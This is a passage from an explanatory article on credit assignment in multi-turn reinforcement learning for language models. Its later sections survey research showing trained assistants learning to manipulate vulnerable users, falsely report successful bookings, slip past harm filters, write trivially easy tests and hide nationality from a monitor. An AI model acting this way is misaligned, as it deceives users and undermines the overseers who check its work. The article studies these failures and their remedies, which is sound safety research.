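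In early 2024, Zhou and colleagues reported that ArCHer needed about a hundredth as much interaction as PPO on tasks in which a model works towards a goal over several turns. They tested models of up to 7 billion parameters. One method that treated tokens as separate actions took more than ten days to converge on a task, while imitating successful runs took less than a day. IterPO later did better than ArCHer in most of its negotiation tests.

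### Turn-PPO

Turn-PPO applies PPO's critic and its limit on policy changes to turns instead of tokens. Li and colleagues argue that a token-level critic has to handle two different kinds of step, because a step within a reply adds one token that the model chose, while a step between replies adds a whole block of text from the environment. Turn-PPO's critic makes one prediction after each message from the environment, and all the tokens in the next reply share the resulting credit.

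The credit comes from a standard formula called generalised advantage estimation:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t), \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Each $\delta_t$ measures how much the expected outcome changed over one turn. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how heavily credit depends on what happened later rather than on the critic's next prediction. A larger $\lambda$ reduces bias but adds noise. In the paper's tests, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.9$ worked best.

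With these settings and an accurate critic, the critic's estimate drops by 0.26 as soon as the assistant half-concedes at turn 6, so the penalty falls on the right reply whatever $\lambda$ is. If the estimate doesn't drop until the endorsement, the only signal is the −1 at turn 20, and $(0.99 \times 0.9)^{14}$, or 20 per cent, of it reaches turn 6. A low $\lambda$ therefore weakens the signal from slow harms only when the critic fails to predict them, whereas a low $\gamma$ weakens it even with a perfect critic.

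PPO stops pushing a probability further once it has changed by more than a set proportion, here 20 per cent. Turn-PPO applies this limit to the probability of the whole reply. If every token in a 200-token reply becomes 0.1 per cent more probable, the whole reply becomes 22 per cent more probable and exceeds the limit. The limit therefore takes effect much more often than in token-level PPO, and the researchers credit this with making training smoother.

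The Turn-PPO experiments used WebShop, a simulated shop where a model searches for a product that fits a description, and Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. The table shows average rewards, and "failed" means training collapsed.

| Task and model | GRPO | PPO by token | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
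| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | Failed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Failed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | Failed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Much of the benefit came from having a critic at all, since GRPO, which has no critic, collapsed during training in three of the five cases. The researchers tried several changes to GRPO, such as using a wider variety of problems in each batch, but none prevented the collapse. They attribute it to GRPO's uniform credit and noisy estimates. Assigning credit by turn instead of by token clearly helped in Sokoban, but the gains in WebShop were only 0.01 to 0.03, and the paper gives no margins of error for them.

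### VETTA

If a reply contains one bad sentence, Turn-PPO penalises its good sentences just as much. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, keep the turn's advantage and add a correction for each token. For token $j$ of turn $k$, the credit is

$$A_{k,j} = A_k^{\text{turn}} + \alpha\Bigl(A_{k,j}^{\text{tok}} - \overline{A_k^{\text{tok}}}\Bigr),$$

where the bar marks the average over the tokens in that reply and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Suppose the half-concession has a turn advantage of −0.3, and its three phrases have token-level advantages of 0, −0.1 and −0.5. Their average is −0.2. With $\alpha = 1$, the phrases get −0.1, −0.2 and −0.6. The average is still −0.3, but the phrase that concedes the point gets most of the blame.

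One small critic makes both turn-level and token-level predictions through separate outputs. The discount factor is 0.95 for turns and 1 for tokens, so a longer reply doesn't cause later rewards to be discounted more.

Besides WebShop and Sokoban, Chen and colleagues used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments. In Sokoban, they tested both rewards given only at the end and more frequent rewards. The table gives success rates for Sokoban and ScienceWorld. GiGPO is related to GRPO but also compares actions taken from the same situation in different runs.

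| Method | Sokoban, reward at the end | Sokoban, frequent rewards | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.7% | 60.9% | 38.1% |
| GiGPO | 63.8% | 47.7% | 40.2% |
| PPO by token | 35.4% | 29.2% | 40.6% |
| Turn-PPO | 78.1% | 78.7% | 50.7% |
| VETTA | 84.9% | 80.7% | 52.2% |

Valuing whole turns accounts for most of the improvement over token-level PPO here, and the token corrections add 1.5 to 6.8 points. With a 7-billion-parameter model, VETTA reached 95.5 per cent on ALFWorld, against 94.3 for Turn-PPO, and 76.0 per cent on WebShop, against 75.2 for GiGPO. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it led the best alternative by about 6 points on both. However, token-level PPO did slightly better than Turn-PPO on WebShop with the smaller model.

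The researchers also kept the critic fixed and changed only the credit that the smaller model received on WebShop. The success rate was 59.8 per cent with the turn advantage alone, 67.4 with token advantages alone and 55.0 when they added the two. Subtracting the average before adding them raised it to 72.8. But turn credit with a critic trained only on turns reached 68.0, so the fairest estimate of the gain from token advantages is about 5 points. The margins of error in the main results come from running the same trained model three times, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if the model were retrained.

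Turn-PPO's and VETTA's results all come from games, a simulated shop and other text environments. None of these tasks included a real or simulated user who could be persuaded, annoyed or misled. Software determines the effect of each action, so a critic can predict the results much more easily than it could predict where a conversation about a property fund will lead. The experiments are good evidence that valuing whole turns can make training more stable, but they only weakly support the claim that it identifies the turn responsible for a bad outcome in a dialogue.

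### Mixing immediate and later rewards in emotional support

*MICA* applies turn-level credit to dialogue, though with simulated users. GiGPO's comparisons don't work in dialogue because two conversations differ from the first reply onwards and almost never return to the same situation, so MICA compares rewards at the same turn number.

An AI judge uses three numbers, $x_t$, $y_t$ and $z_t$, to describe the user's remaining need for cognitive, affective and proactive empathy. All three are zero when the user's needs are met. The distance from zero is $\phi_t = \sqrt{x_t^2 + y_t^2 + z_t^2}$, and the reward for a turn is the reduction in distance, $r_t = \phi_{t-1} - \phi_t$. If the user starts at (3, 4, 0), the distance is 5. A reply that moves the user to (3, 0, 0) reduces the distance to 3 and earns a reward of 2.

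MICA samples four conversations from each opening and calculates the discounted return from every turn, $R_t = \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{i-t} r_i$, with $\gamma = 0.95$. The credit for a reply is

$$A_t = \alpha\,\frac{R_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{r_t - \mu}{\sigma},$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$. Here $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the average and the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the returns at turn $t$ across the four conversations. The other average and spread, $\mu$ and $\sigma$, cover the immediate rewards at all turns. The researchers treat the two parts differently because returns change systematically with the turn number, while immediate rewards don't.

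They tested the trained models on EMPA, a benchmark of 30 difficult emotional-support cases in which Gemini 2.5 Pro plays the user and judges the replies. The table gives average scores, where higher is better. REINFORCE++, another algorithm without a critic, used only the immediate rewards here.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | REINFORCE++ | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
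| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

GRPO received the sum of the same turn rewards, so MICA does better because of how it distributes the credit, not because it has extra information. The ablations support combining immediate rewards with returns. Qwen3-8B scored 38.5 with immediate rewards alone, 36.1 with returns alone and 41.5 with both. Qwen2.5-7B scored 50.8, 54.5 and 58.2, respectively. When training used immediate rewards alone, rewarding the distance itself instead of its reduction gave Qwen3-8B only 18.2, because a poor reply late in a good conversation then scored better than a good reply early in a difficult one.

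The exact weighting matters less. Over five trials, Qwen2.5-7B passed an average of 8.0 of the 30 cases with immediate rewards alone, 9.0 with an equal mixture and 8.4 with returns alone. These averages are close, but with immediate rewards alone, the results varied over three times as much from trial to trial as with the mixture. Giving more weight to returns lengthened conversations from about 27 turns to 32. The researchers see this as a sign of less short-sighted support, though a real user might prefer to be helped sooner.

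Training with a different AI judge changed scores by at most 2.7 points, so the method doesn't depend on one particular judge. However, no real users took part. Both halves of the credit also measure the same thing, so MICA shares EIBench's weakness when a user welcomes a concession.

### A slower level that sets the short-term rewards

Some outcomes arrive too rarely for any of these methods. A company might learn only once a month, after hundreds of replies, whether a user renews a subscription. Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025), in *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*, use such outcomes to decide which short-term rewards the assistant should follow, instead of assigning credit to single replies.

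Training has two levels. At the fast level, the assistant learns from plentiful ratings of single replies, such as one score for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. It learns to answer well under different weightings of these scores, and the prompt tells it which weighting to use. The slow level then chooses a weighting for each kind of user. To learn from past conversations, it maximises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{p_i}\, r_i,$$

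where $x_i$ describes the user, $a_i$ is the weighting used, $p_i$ is the probability with which the earlier system chose it and $r_i$ is the long-term outcome. Dividing by $p_i$ corrects for weightings that the earlier system tried more often than others.

The slow level needs little data because it has only a few options to choose from, and the fast level has already learned to write sensible replies. Rastogi and colleagues illustrate this with a calculation, using numbers chosen to suit the argument, in which the fast level has learned 49 of 50 parameters. The slow level then needs about 98 per cent fewer long-term outcomes than it would need to learn all 50. The saving is still 88 per cent after allowing for the short-term data.

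In their conversation experiment, Llama-2-7b-chat answered questions from Anthropic's dataset. A second copy played a user, either a child who wanted to avoid harmful content or an expert who wanted accurate and relevant answers. This copy wrote the follow-up questions and rated each reply. After five turns, the larger Llama-3-70b judged whether that user would be satisfied with the whole conversation. The slow level chose between two weightings, either 80 per cent harmlessness and 20 per cent helpfulness or the reverse.

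Averaged over five random seeds, choosing a weighting for each user gave higher satisfaction over the whole conversation than using the same one for everybody. Training only for the rating of each reply did worse, because some replies were acceptable individually but harmful to the conversation as a whole. The experiment shows that the method works in a simple case, but with only two kinds of user and two weightings, a developer could have written the same rule by hand.

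In the property fund case, this approach would avoid the problem of discounting. Suppose the fast level scores replies for the user's approval and for accuracy, and the half-concession scores well only on approval. If outcomes show that people who ask about investments fare better when accuracy has 80 per cent of the weight, the assistant will learn to hold firm at turn 6, and no reward has to travel back fourteen turns. But the developer must have thought to score accuracy, and must eventually find out how the investments turned out. The method also treats each user message as independent of the assistant's earlier replies. Rastogi and colleagues leave for future work situations that build on one another, such as a user's false belief growing stronger with every concession.

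## The objection that rewarding outcomes teaches influence over the user

The methods described so far take the final score as given and work out how to share it among the turns. But the score often depends on the user, so an assistant may be able to raise it by changing the user instead of by helping. The objection runs as follows:

1. The final score often depends on the user's state or verdict, such as a mood, a belief, a rating or a decision to buy.
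2. The assistant's earlier replies can change that state.
3. Accurate credit rewards whichever replies changed it.
4. If a high score doesn't always mean a good result, better credit assignment can therefore make the assistant better at manipulating its user.

The objection concerns scores that an assistant can raise by misleading or flattering people. Influencing people isn't wrong in itself. A tutor changes what a student believes, and a good support worker calms an angry customer.

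### When the score depends on the user

Some outcomes don't depend on the user's opinion. A program passes or fails a set of hidden tests whatever the user thinks of it. A sale, as in IterPO's Craigslist negotiations, is a mixed case because the price is a fact but the buyer has to agree to it.

In work on emotional support, the score is usually the user's emotional state. In *RLVER* (2025), the final reward is a simulated user's emotion score at the end of the conversation, divided by its maximum of 100. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) extends the idea to practical tasks, crediting a reply for improving the simulated user's emotion more than other replies to the same history would have.

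Developers have practical reasons to use such scores. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* found that a simulated user's own ratings worked as well as rewards from a separate AI judge and cut the computation for reinforcement learning by more than half. *RLVER* uses an emotion score in the hope of avoiding reward hacking, because a learned reward model can have hidden faults that an assistant can exploit. An emotion score is easier to inspect, but an assistant can still raise it by telling the user something pleasant and false.

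### Whether replies change the user

In the RLHS study, Liang and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of two shopping assistants, so the large gap in regret between the groups is good evidence that an assistant's replies can change what people believe and buy.

*PRISM-X* (2026), which compares real and simulated conversations, found that models and real users influenced each other. When either showed more relationship-seeking behaviour, the other tended to show more too. Simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, from their first response onwards, while real users were less sycophantic than the models and changed only gently. An experiment with simulated users may therefore exaggerate how readily a person goes along with an assistant.

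### What accurate credit adds

Suppose the developer of the property fund assistant uses the user's final rating as the return, and the user gives a 1 if the assistant endorses the loan and a 0 if it doesn't. Every advantage in the twenty-turn concession example changes sign. Half-conceding at turn 6 raises the chance of a good rating from 0.1 to 0.4, so it gets a credit of +0.3, and holding firm gets −0.1. These credits are accurate, and training on them teaches the assistant to start giving way fourteen turns before the endorsement.

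Uniform credit would teach the assistant the same bad habit, but more slowly. A half-concession would get +0.9 in the 40 per cent of cases that end in an endorsement and −0.1 in the rest, which also averages +0.3. Better credit assignment removes this noise, so the assistant needs fewer conversations to learn the habit.

The table separates errors in the score from errors in the credit. The rows with inaccurate credit assign the whole outcome to the endorsement.

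| Final score | Credit | Half-concession, turn 6 | Endorsement, turn 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe ending | Accurate | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Safe ending | Inaccurate | 0 | −1 |
| User's rating | Accurate | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| User's rating | Inaccurate | 0 | +1 |

When the score is flawed, inaccurate credit assignment gives some protection, because the assistant learns to endorse the loan but not to prepare the user for it. More accurate credit assignment can't fix a score that rewards the wrong outcome.

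### Training on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of the objection in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an already safety-trained model, in four kinds of conversation with simulated users.

| Conversation | Situation | Turns | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|---|
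| Therapy | The user wants support for a harmful habit | 1 | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | The user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | 2 | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | The user is unsure about trying something harmful | 2 | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | The user asks a question that reveals an opinion | 1 | To agree, even with extreme views |

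A language model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10, and the conversation's score was the average. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down. Training then applied a form of uniform credit, making every reply in the top group more probable and every reply in the bottom group less probable.

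Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, and it also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. But two of the four kinds of conversation had only one turn, so they had no credit to divide between turns. The experiment is strong evidence that a flawed score can teach manipulation, and shows that this doesn't require accurate credit. It provides little evidence of how much worse accurate credit would make the problem.

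If the objection is right, longer conversations should lead to more harm. Williams and colleagues also tried training on conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps, but training was unstable at the longer length. They still expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve.

### Targeting the users who can be influenced

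It isn't realistic that every user in the therapy conversations would reward encouragement of a harmful habit, so the researchers made only some of them vulnerable and gave the assistant a short description of each user. Even when only 2 per cent were vulnerable, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The assistant learned to tell vulnerable users from others even when their descriptions didn't mention gullibility. In one follow-up, the descriptions differed only in saying that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the assistant learned to use that difference. In another, half the users were vulnerable and both groups opened with identical messages, so the assistant could tell them apart only by talking to them. After training, 75 per cent of its conversations with vulnerable users were harmful, compared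 with 20 per cent of its conversations with the others.

This behaviour would not show up in an average over all users. When 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

### Remedies that failed

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety data into the training. Harmful behaviour fell only a little, even when this data made up 75 per cent of the total. The models did better on the safety tests, however, so a developer relying on those tests might have concluded that the remedy had worked.

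They then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried versions that used a simple instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, or the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to discourage people from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

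The filter missed much of this behaviour, despite being told that the user couldn't see the failed booking and that hiding the error counted as deception. In the therapy and political conversations, it removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from the remaining borderline ones.

These experiments used 2024 models and no real users, and the researchers built in some of the incentives. For example, the booking tool always failed, and users who took the harmful action in the advice conversations always had a good experience. Williams and colleagues meant to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how common it is.

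### Later evidence from real users

Training on real users' reactions has since produced a milder version of the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, the reward included a prediction of whether a user would react to a reply with "Love". Users had often reacted this way to friendly farewells, so the assistant began to overuse farewells. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent to 2.0 per cent when the reaction had a moderate weight and to 2.8 per cent when it had a large one. The researchers found that testing several weights and choosing a suitable one effectively limited this. Extra goodbyes are harmless and easy to notice, unlike the behaviour in the booking conversations.

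*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines the more serious risk that an assistant may weaken people's control over their own beliefs and decisions. Interactions that the researchers flagged as having moderate or severe potential for this received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated other replies, so the finding doesn't show which turns users liked or that they liked the risky part. Still, it suggests that rewarding thumbs-up ratings could favour such conversations, a worry the GPT-4o rollback also raised.

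### Rewarding a forecast instead of the outcome

One response is to stop using later outcomes to train earlier replies. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single-step reward hacking, where one bad action gets a high reward, from multi-step reward hacking, where the high return requires at least two steps that wouldn't have been enough separately. A half-concession that prepares the user to welcome a later endorsement is an example of multi-step hacking.

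MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Applied to a conversation, it trains the assistant to choose the reply

$$y_t = \arg\max_y \bigl[r^I(h_t, y) + r^A(h_t, y)\bigr],$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the reply will be for the rest of the conversation. No later reward enters the formula, so the discount factor is in effect 0. The approval is a forecast label, and all planning has to come from the overseer.

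Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an assistant has no incentive to control later states or rewards. If a half-concession at turn 6 makes the user more likely to praise the assistant at turn 20, the praise doesn't count towards turn 6. The assistant still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval of its current reply, so it may learn to make a bad reply look good.

### The MONA experiments

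The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. None of the settings included a user.

In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The first reward checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were very easy to pass, sometimes with the same answer for every test, and then to write code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

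In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to accept or reject the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh, and the monitor didn't detect this. The MONA model's score was roughly the best possible for a model that doesn't use nationality.

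In the third setting, Camera Dropbox, a program had to push one box into a hole on a small grid. It could earn extra reward by blocking a camera with one box and then pushing both in. The program didn't do this when it looked only one step ahead, and it became more likely to do it when it looked further ahead. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced this result and began testing approval that a model learns instead of approval that researchers calculate.

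### What MONA excludes, and what it costs

The protection depends on how the overseer forms the forecast. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried replacing the forecast with a simulation, in which a frozen copy of the model finished each task and its final reward became the approval. The hidden use of nationality came back, because a summary that covertly steered the frozen model towards the right decision earned more approval.

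This result counts against several methods described earlier. Replaying a conversation with a simulated user also rewards a reply for what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues consider approval based on simulated outcomes better than nothing, because the assistant can't learn to exploit anything the simulator leaves out, but they think it gives up most of MONA's benefits. IterPO resembles MONA more closely because it trains one turn at a time, but its critic learns from the returns of real conversations, so a reply that manipulates the user into a better final score still earns credit.

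MONA's main drawback is lower performance. It can't discover a good strategy that the overseer wouldn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go-playing system AlphaGo that experts at first took for a blunder. In Camera Dropbox, the program had to look further ahead to perform well when the researchers added noise to the forecasts.

The ask-or-guess example shows how much an overseer's error can reduce the assistant's success rate. If the overseer expects a question to lead to success 80 per cent of the time, the assistant learns to ask. If the overseer mistakenly expects 30 per cent, the assistant learns to guess and succeeds only 40 per cent of the time. Ordinary training would correct this error from the outcomes, but MONA is designed not to use them.

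MONA also doesn't solve single-step sycophancy, such as agreeing with a user's false belief because the rater likes agreement. Farquhar and colleagues advise against training today's systems with it, because the risks are still limited and developers can usually detect and fix reward hacking. They developed it for systems whose plans people won't be able to follow. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly concludes that the method greatly reduces the scope for this kind of failure, but that a very capable system could still exploit the approval.

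### Collecting ratings after the consequences

Liang and colleagues keep the outcome but change when the rating happens. If $z$ is the user's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the state of the world and $U$ the benefit to the user, the two possible ratings are

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(z)}[U(s,z)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s,z)].$$

In the first, the state of the world comes from the user's beliefs $b(z)$, which the assistant can distort. In the second, it comes from a separate model of the world, $P$, which doesn't take the conversation as input. The assistant can still affect what the user decides, but it gains nothing by making the user too optimistic about the result.

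In RLHS, a simulated customer chooses one of three products or none. The customer compares the service with that in another conversation only after the world model has revealed something about the result. RLHS does the same for restaurants and online courses, with 10,000 training comparisons for each.

They measured the real benefit separately from satisfaction. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when a $500 television would have met the requirement scores 0.5. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose while this benefit fell below zero. Training on ratings given after the result raised both.

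Honesty also carried over to unrelated tests, although the models had trained only on shopping. On TrustLLM, a benchmark of trustworthiness, the average score for avoiding hallucination was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after RLHS. Sycophancy scores, where lower is better, changed less, from 0.685 before training to 0.700 with immediate ratings and 0.667 with RLHS.

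Hindsight helps only if there is a result to reveal. It would expose an assistant that falsely claimed a booking had succeeded, because the customer would have no ticket, but it might not expose one that talked the customer out of travelling, because the customer would not expect a ticket. Similarly, in the study with real people, participants who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold in several stages.

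### Training against deception over several turns

A developer can also include the accuracy of the user's beliefs in the score. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied four tasks, including one in which a model tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. Another model plays the buyer, whose beliefs about the house change after each reply.

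Their measure, *belief misalignment*, is the change in the buyer's total error per reply:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\Bigl(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1\Bigr).$$

$\phi$ lists the true features of the house as ones and zeros, $b_0$ and $b_n$ are the buyer's beliefs before the first reply and after the last, and $n$ is the number of replies. The double bars mean the sum of the errors for all the features. A positive score means the conversation left the buyer further from the truth.

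Twenty people rated 60 of these dialogues for deception. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.67 for a count of deceptive replies. A count may miss a reply that misleads without stating anything false.

However, this measure lets truths offset lies. Suppose a buyer starts out undecided about five features, for a total error of 2.5. If the seller takes four replies to tell three truths and two lies, and the buyer believes them all, the error falls to 2 and the score is −0.125, which counts as better than saying nothing.

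Ordinary fine-tuning had mixed effects on deception. In the house task, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model tuned to follow instructions misled the buyer more than its base model did, scoring 0.49 compared with 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a task about nutrition advice, the tuned model misled less, scoring 0.13 compared with 0.44. Abdulhai and colleagues think tuned models deceive more when deceiving helps them succeed at the task.

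They then trained the base model on the house task with about 9,700 dialogue pairs. "Filtered imitation" means imitating a selected set of dialogues, and KTO is the algorithm Williams and colleagues used.

| Training | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Filtered imitation | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, rewarding the task only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
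| KTO, penalising deception | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| REINFORCE, penalising deception | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| PPO, penalising deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO reduced belief misalignment by 78 per cent compared with the instruction-tuned model. The task reward fell by a quarter, although Abdulhai and colleagues say there was no significant sacrifice in performance. Filtered imitation halved the misalignment with almost no loss of task reward. The model trained only for the task didn't become more successful at it, so its result is a poor test of whether rewarding success teaches deception.

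A language model estimated the buyer's beliefs in both training and testing, so the results may overstate how well a real buyer would fare. Even so, the experiment weakens the objection's conclusion. The score depends on the user's state, which earlier replies change, yet training made the assistant more honest because the score compared the user's beliefs with the truth. This measure would also favour holding firm at turn 6 of the property fund conversation. If the user then gave up the false belief, the error would fall from 1 to 0, while agreeing would leave it at 1.

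### Forecasts or measured outcomes

Liang and colleagues recommend hindsight, while Farquhar and colleagues argue that foresight combined with better oversight of single steps will be safer for future superhuman systems. They disagree partly because they use "foresight" differently. In the RLHS study, it means the judgment of a customer who knows only what the assistant has said. MONA's overseer may know more. For example, an overseer with the product specifications could reject a false claim about 8K resolution without waiting for the purchase.

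The disagreement is about whether an assistant can more easily corrupt a forecast or a measured outcome. It can corrupt a forecast by making a bad reply look good, and a measured outcome by changing whatever produces the measurement, which may be a record, a set of tests or the user. The experiments suggest that the answer depends on the outcome.

| Outcome | Signal that is harder to corrupt | Reason |
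|---|---|---|
| A booking in the airline's records | Measurement | The assistant's claims don't change the records |
| Whether a purchase meets a stated need | Measurement, or a forecast by someone with the specifications | The customer's own forecast relies on the assistant |
| Code that passes the assistant's own tests | Forecast | The assistant can write easy tests |
| The user's final mood or rating | Forecast by an overseer who knows the facts | Flattery can raise the rating |
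| A financial loss years later | Forecast | The measurement comes too late for training |

Informed forecasts can also mislead an overseer. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who relies on a prediction market, where traders bet on how well the assistant will do. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden clue about nationality and correctly predict a high reward, leading the overseer to approve the summary. An overseer should therefore judge whether a reply is a good way to help the user, rather than predict whether it will score well.

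An overseer who knows that any fund can lose money can clearly judge the half-concession at turn 6 better than the user can in a final rating. But an overseer with no independent information about the fund may forecast no better than the user, and only the eventual result could correct that forecast. Neither team compared an informed overseer's forecasts with hindsight ratings in conversations with real people.
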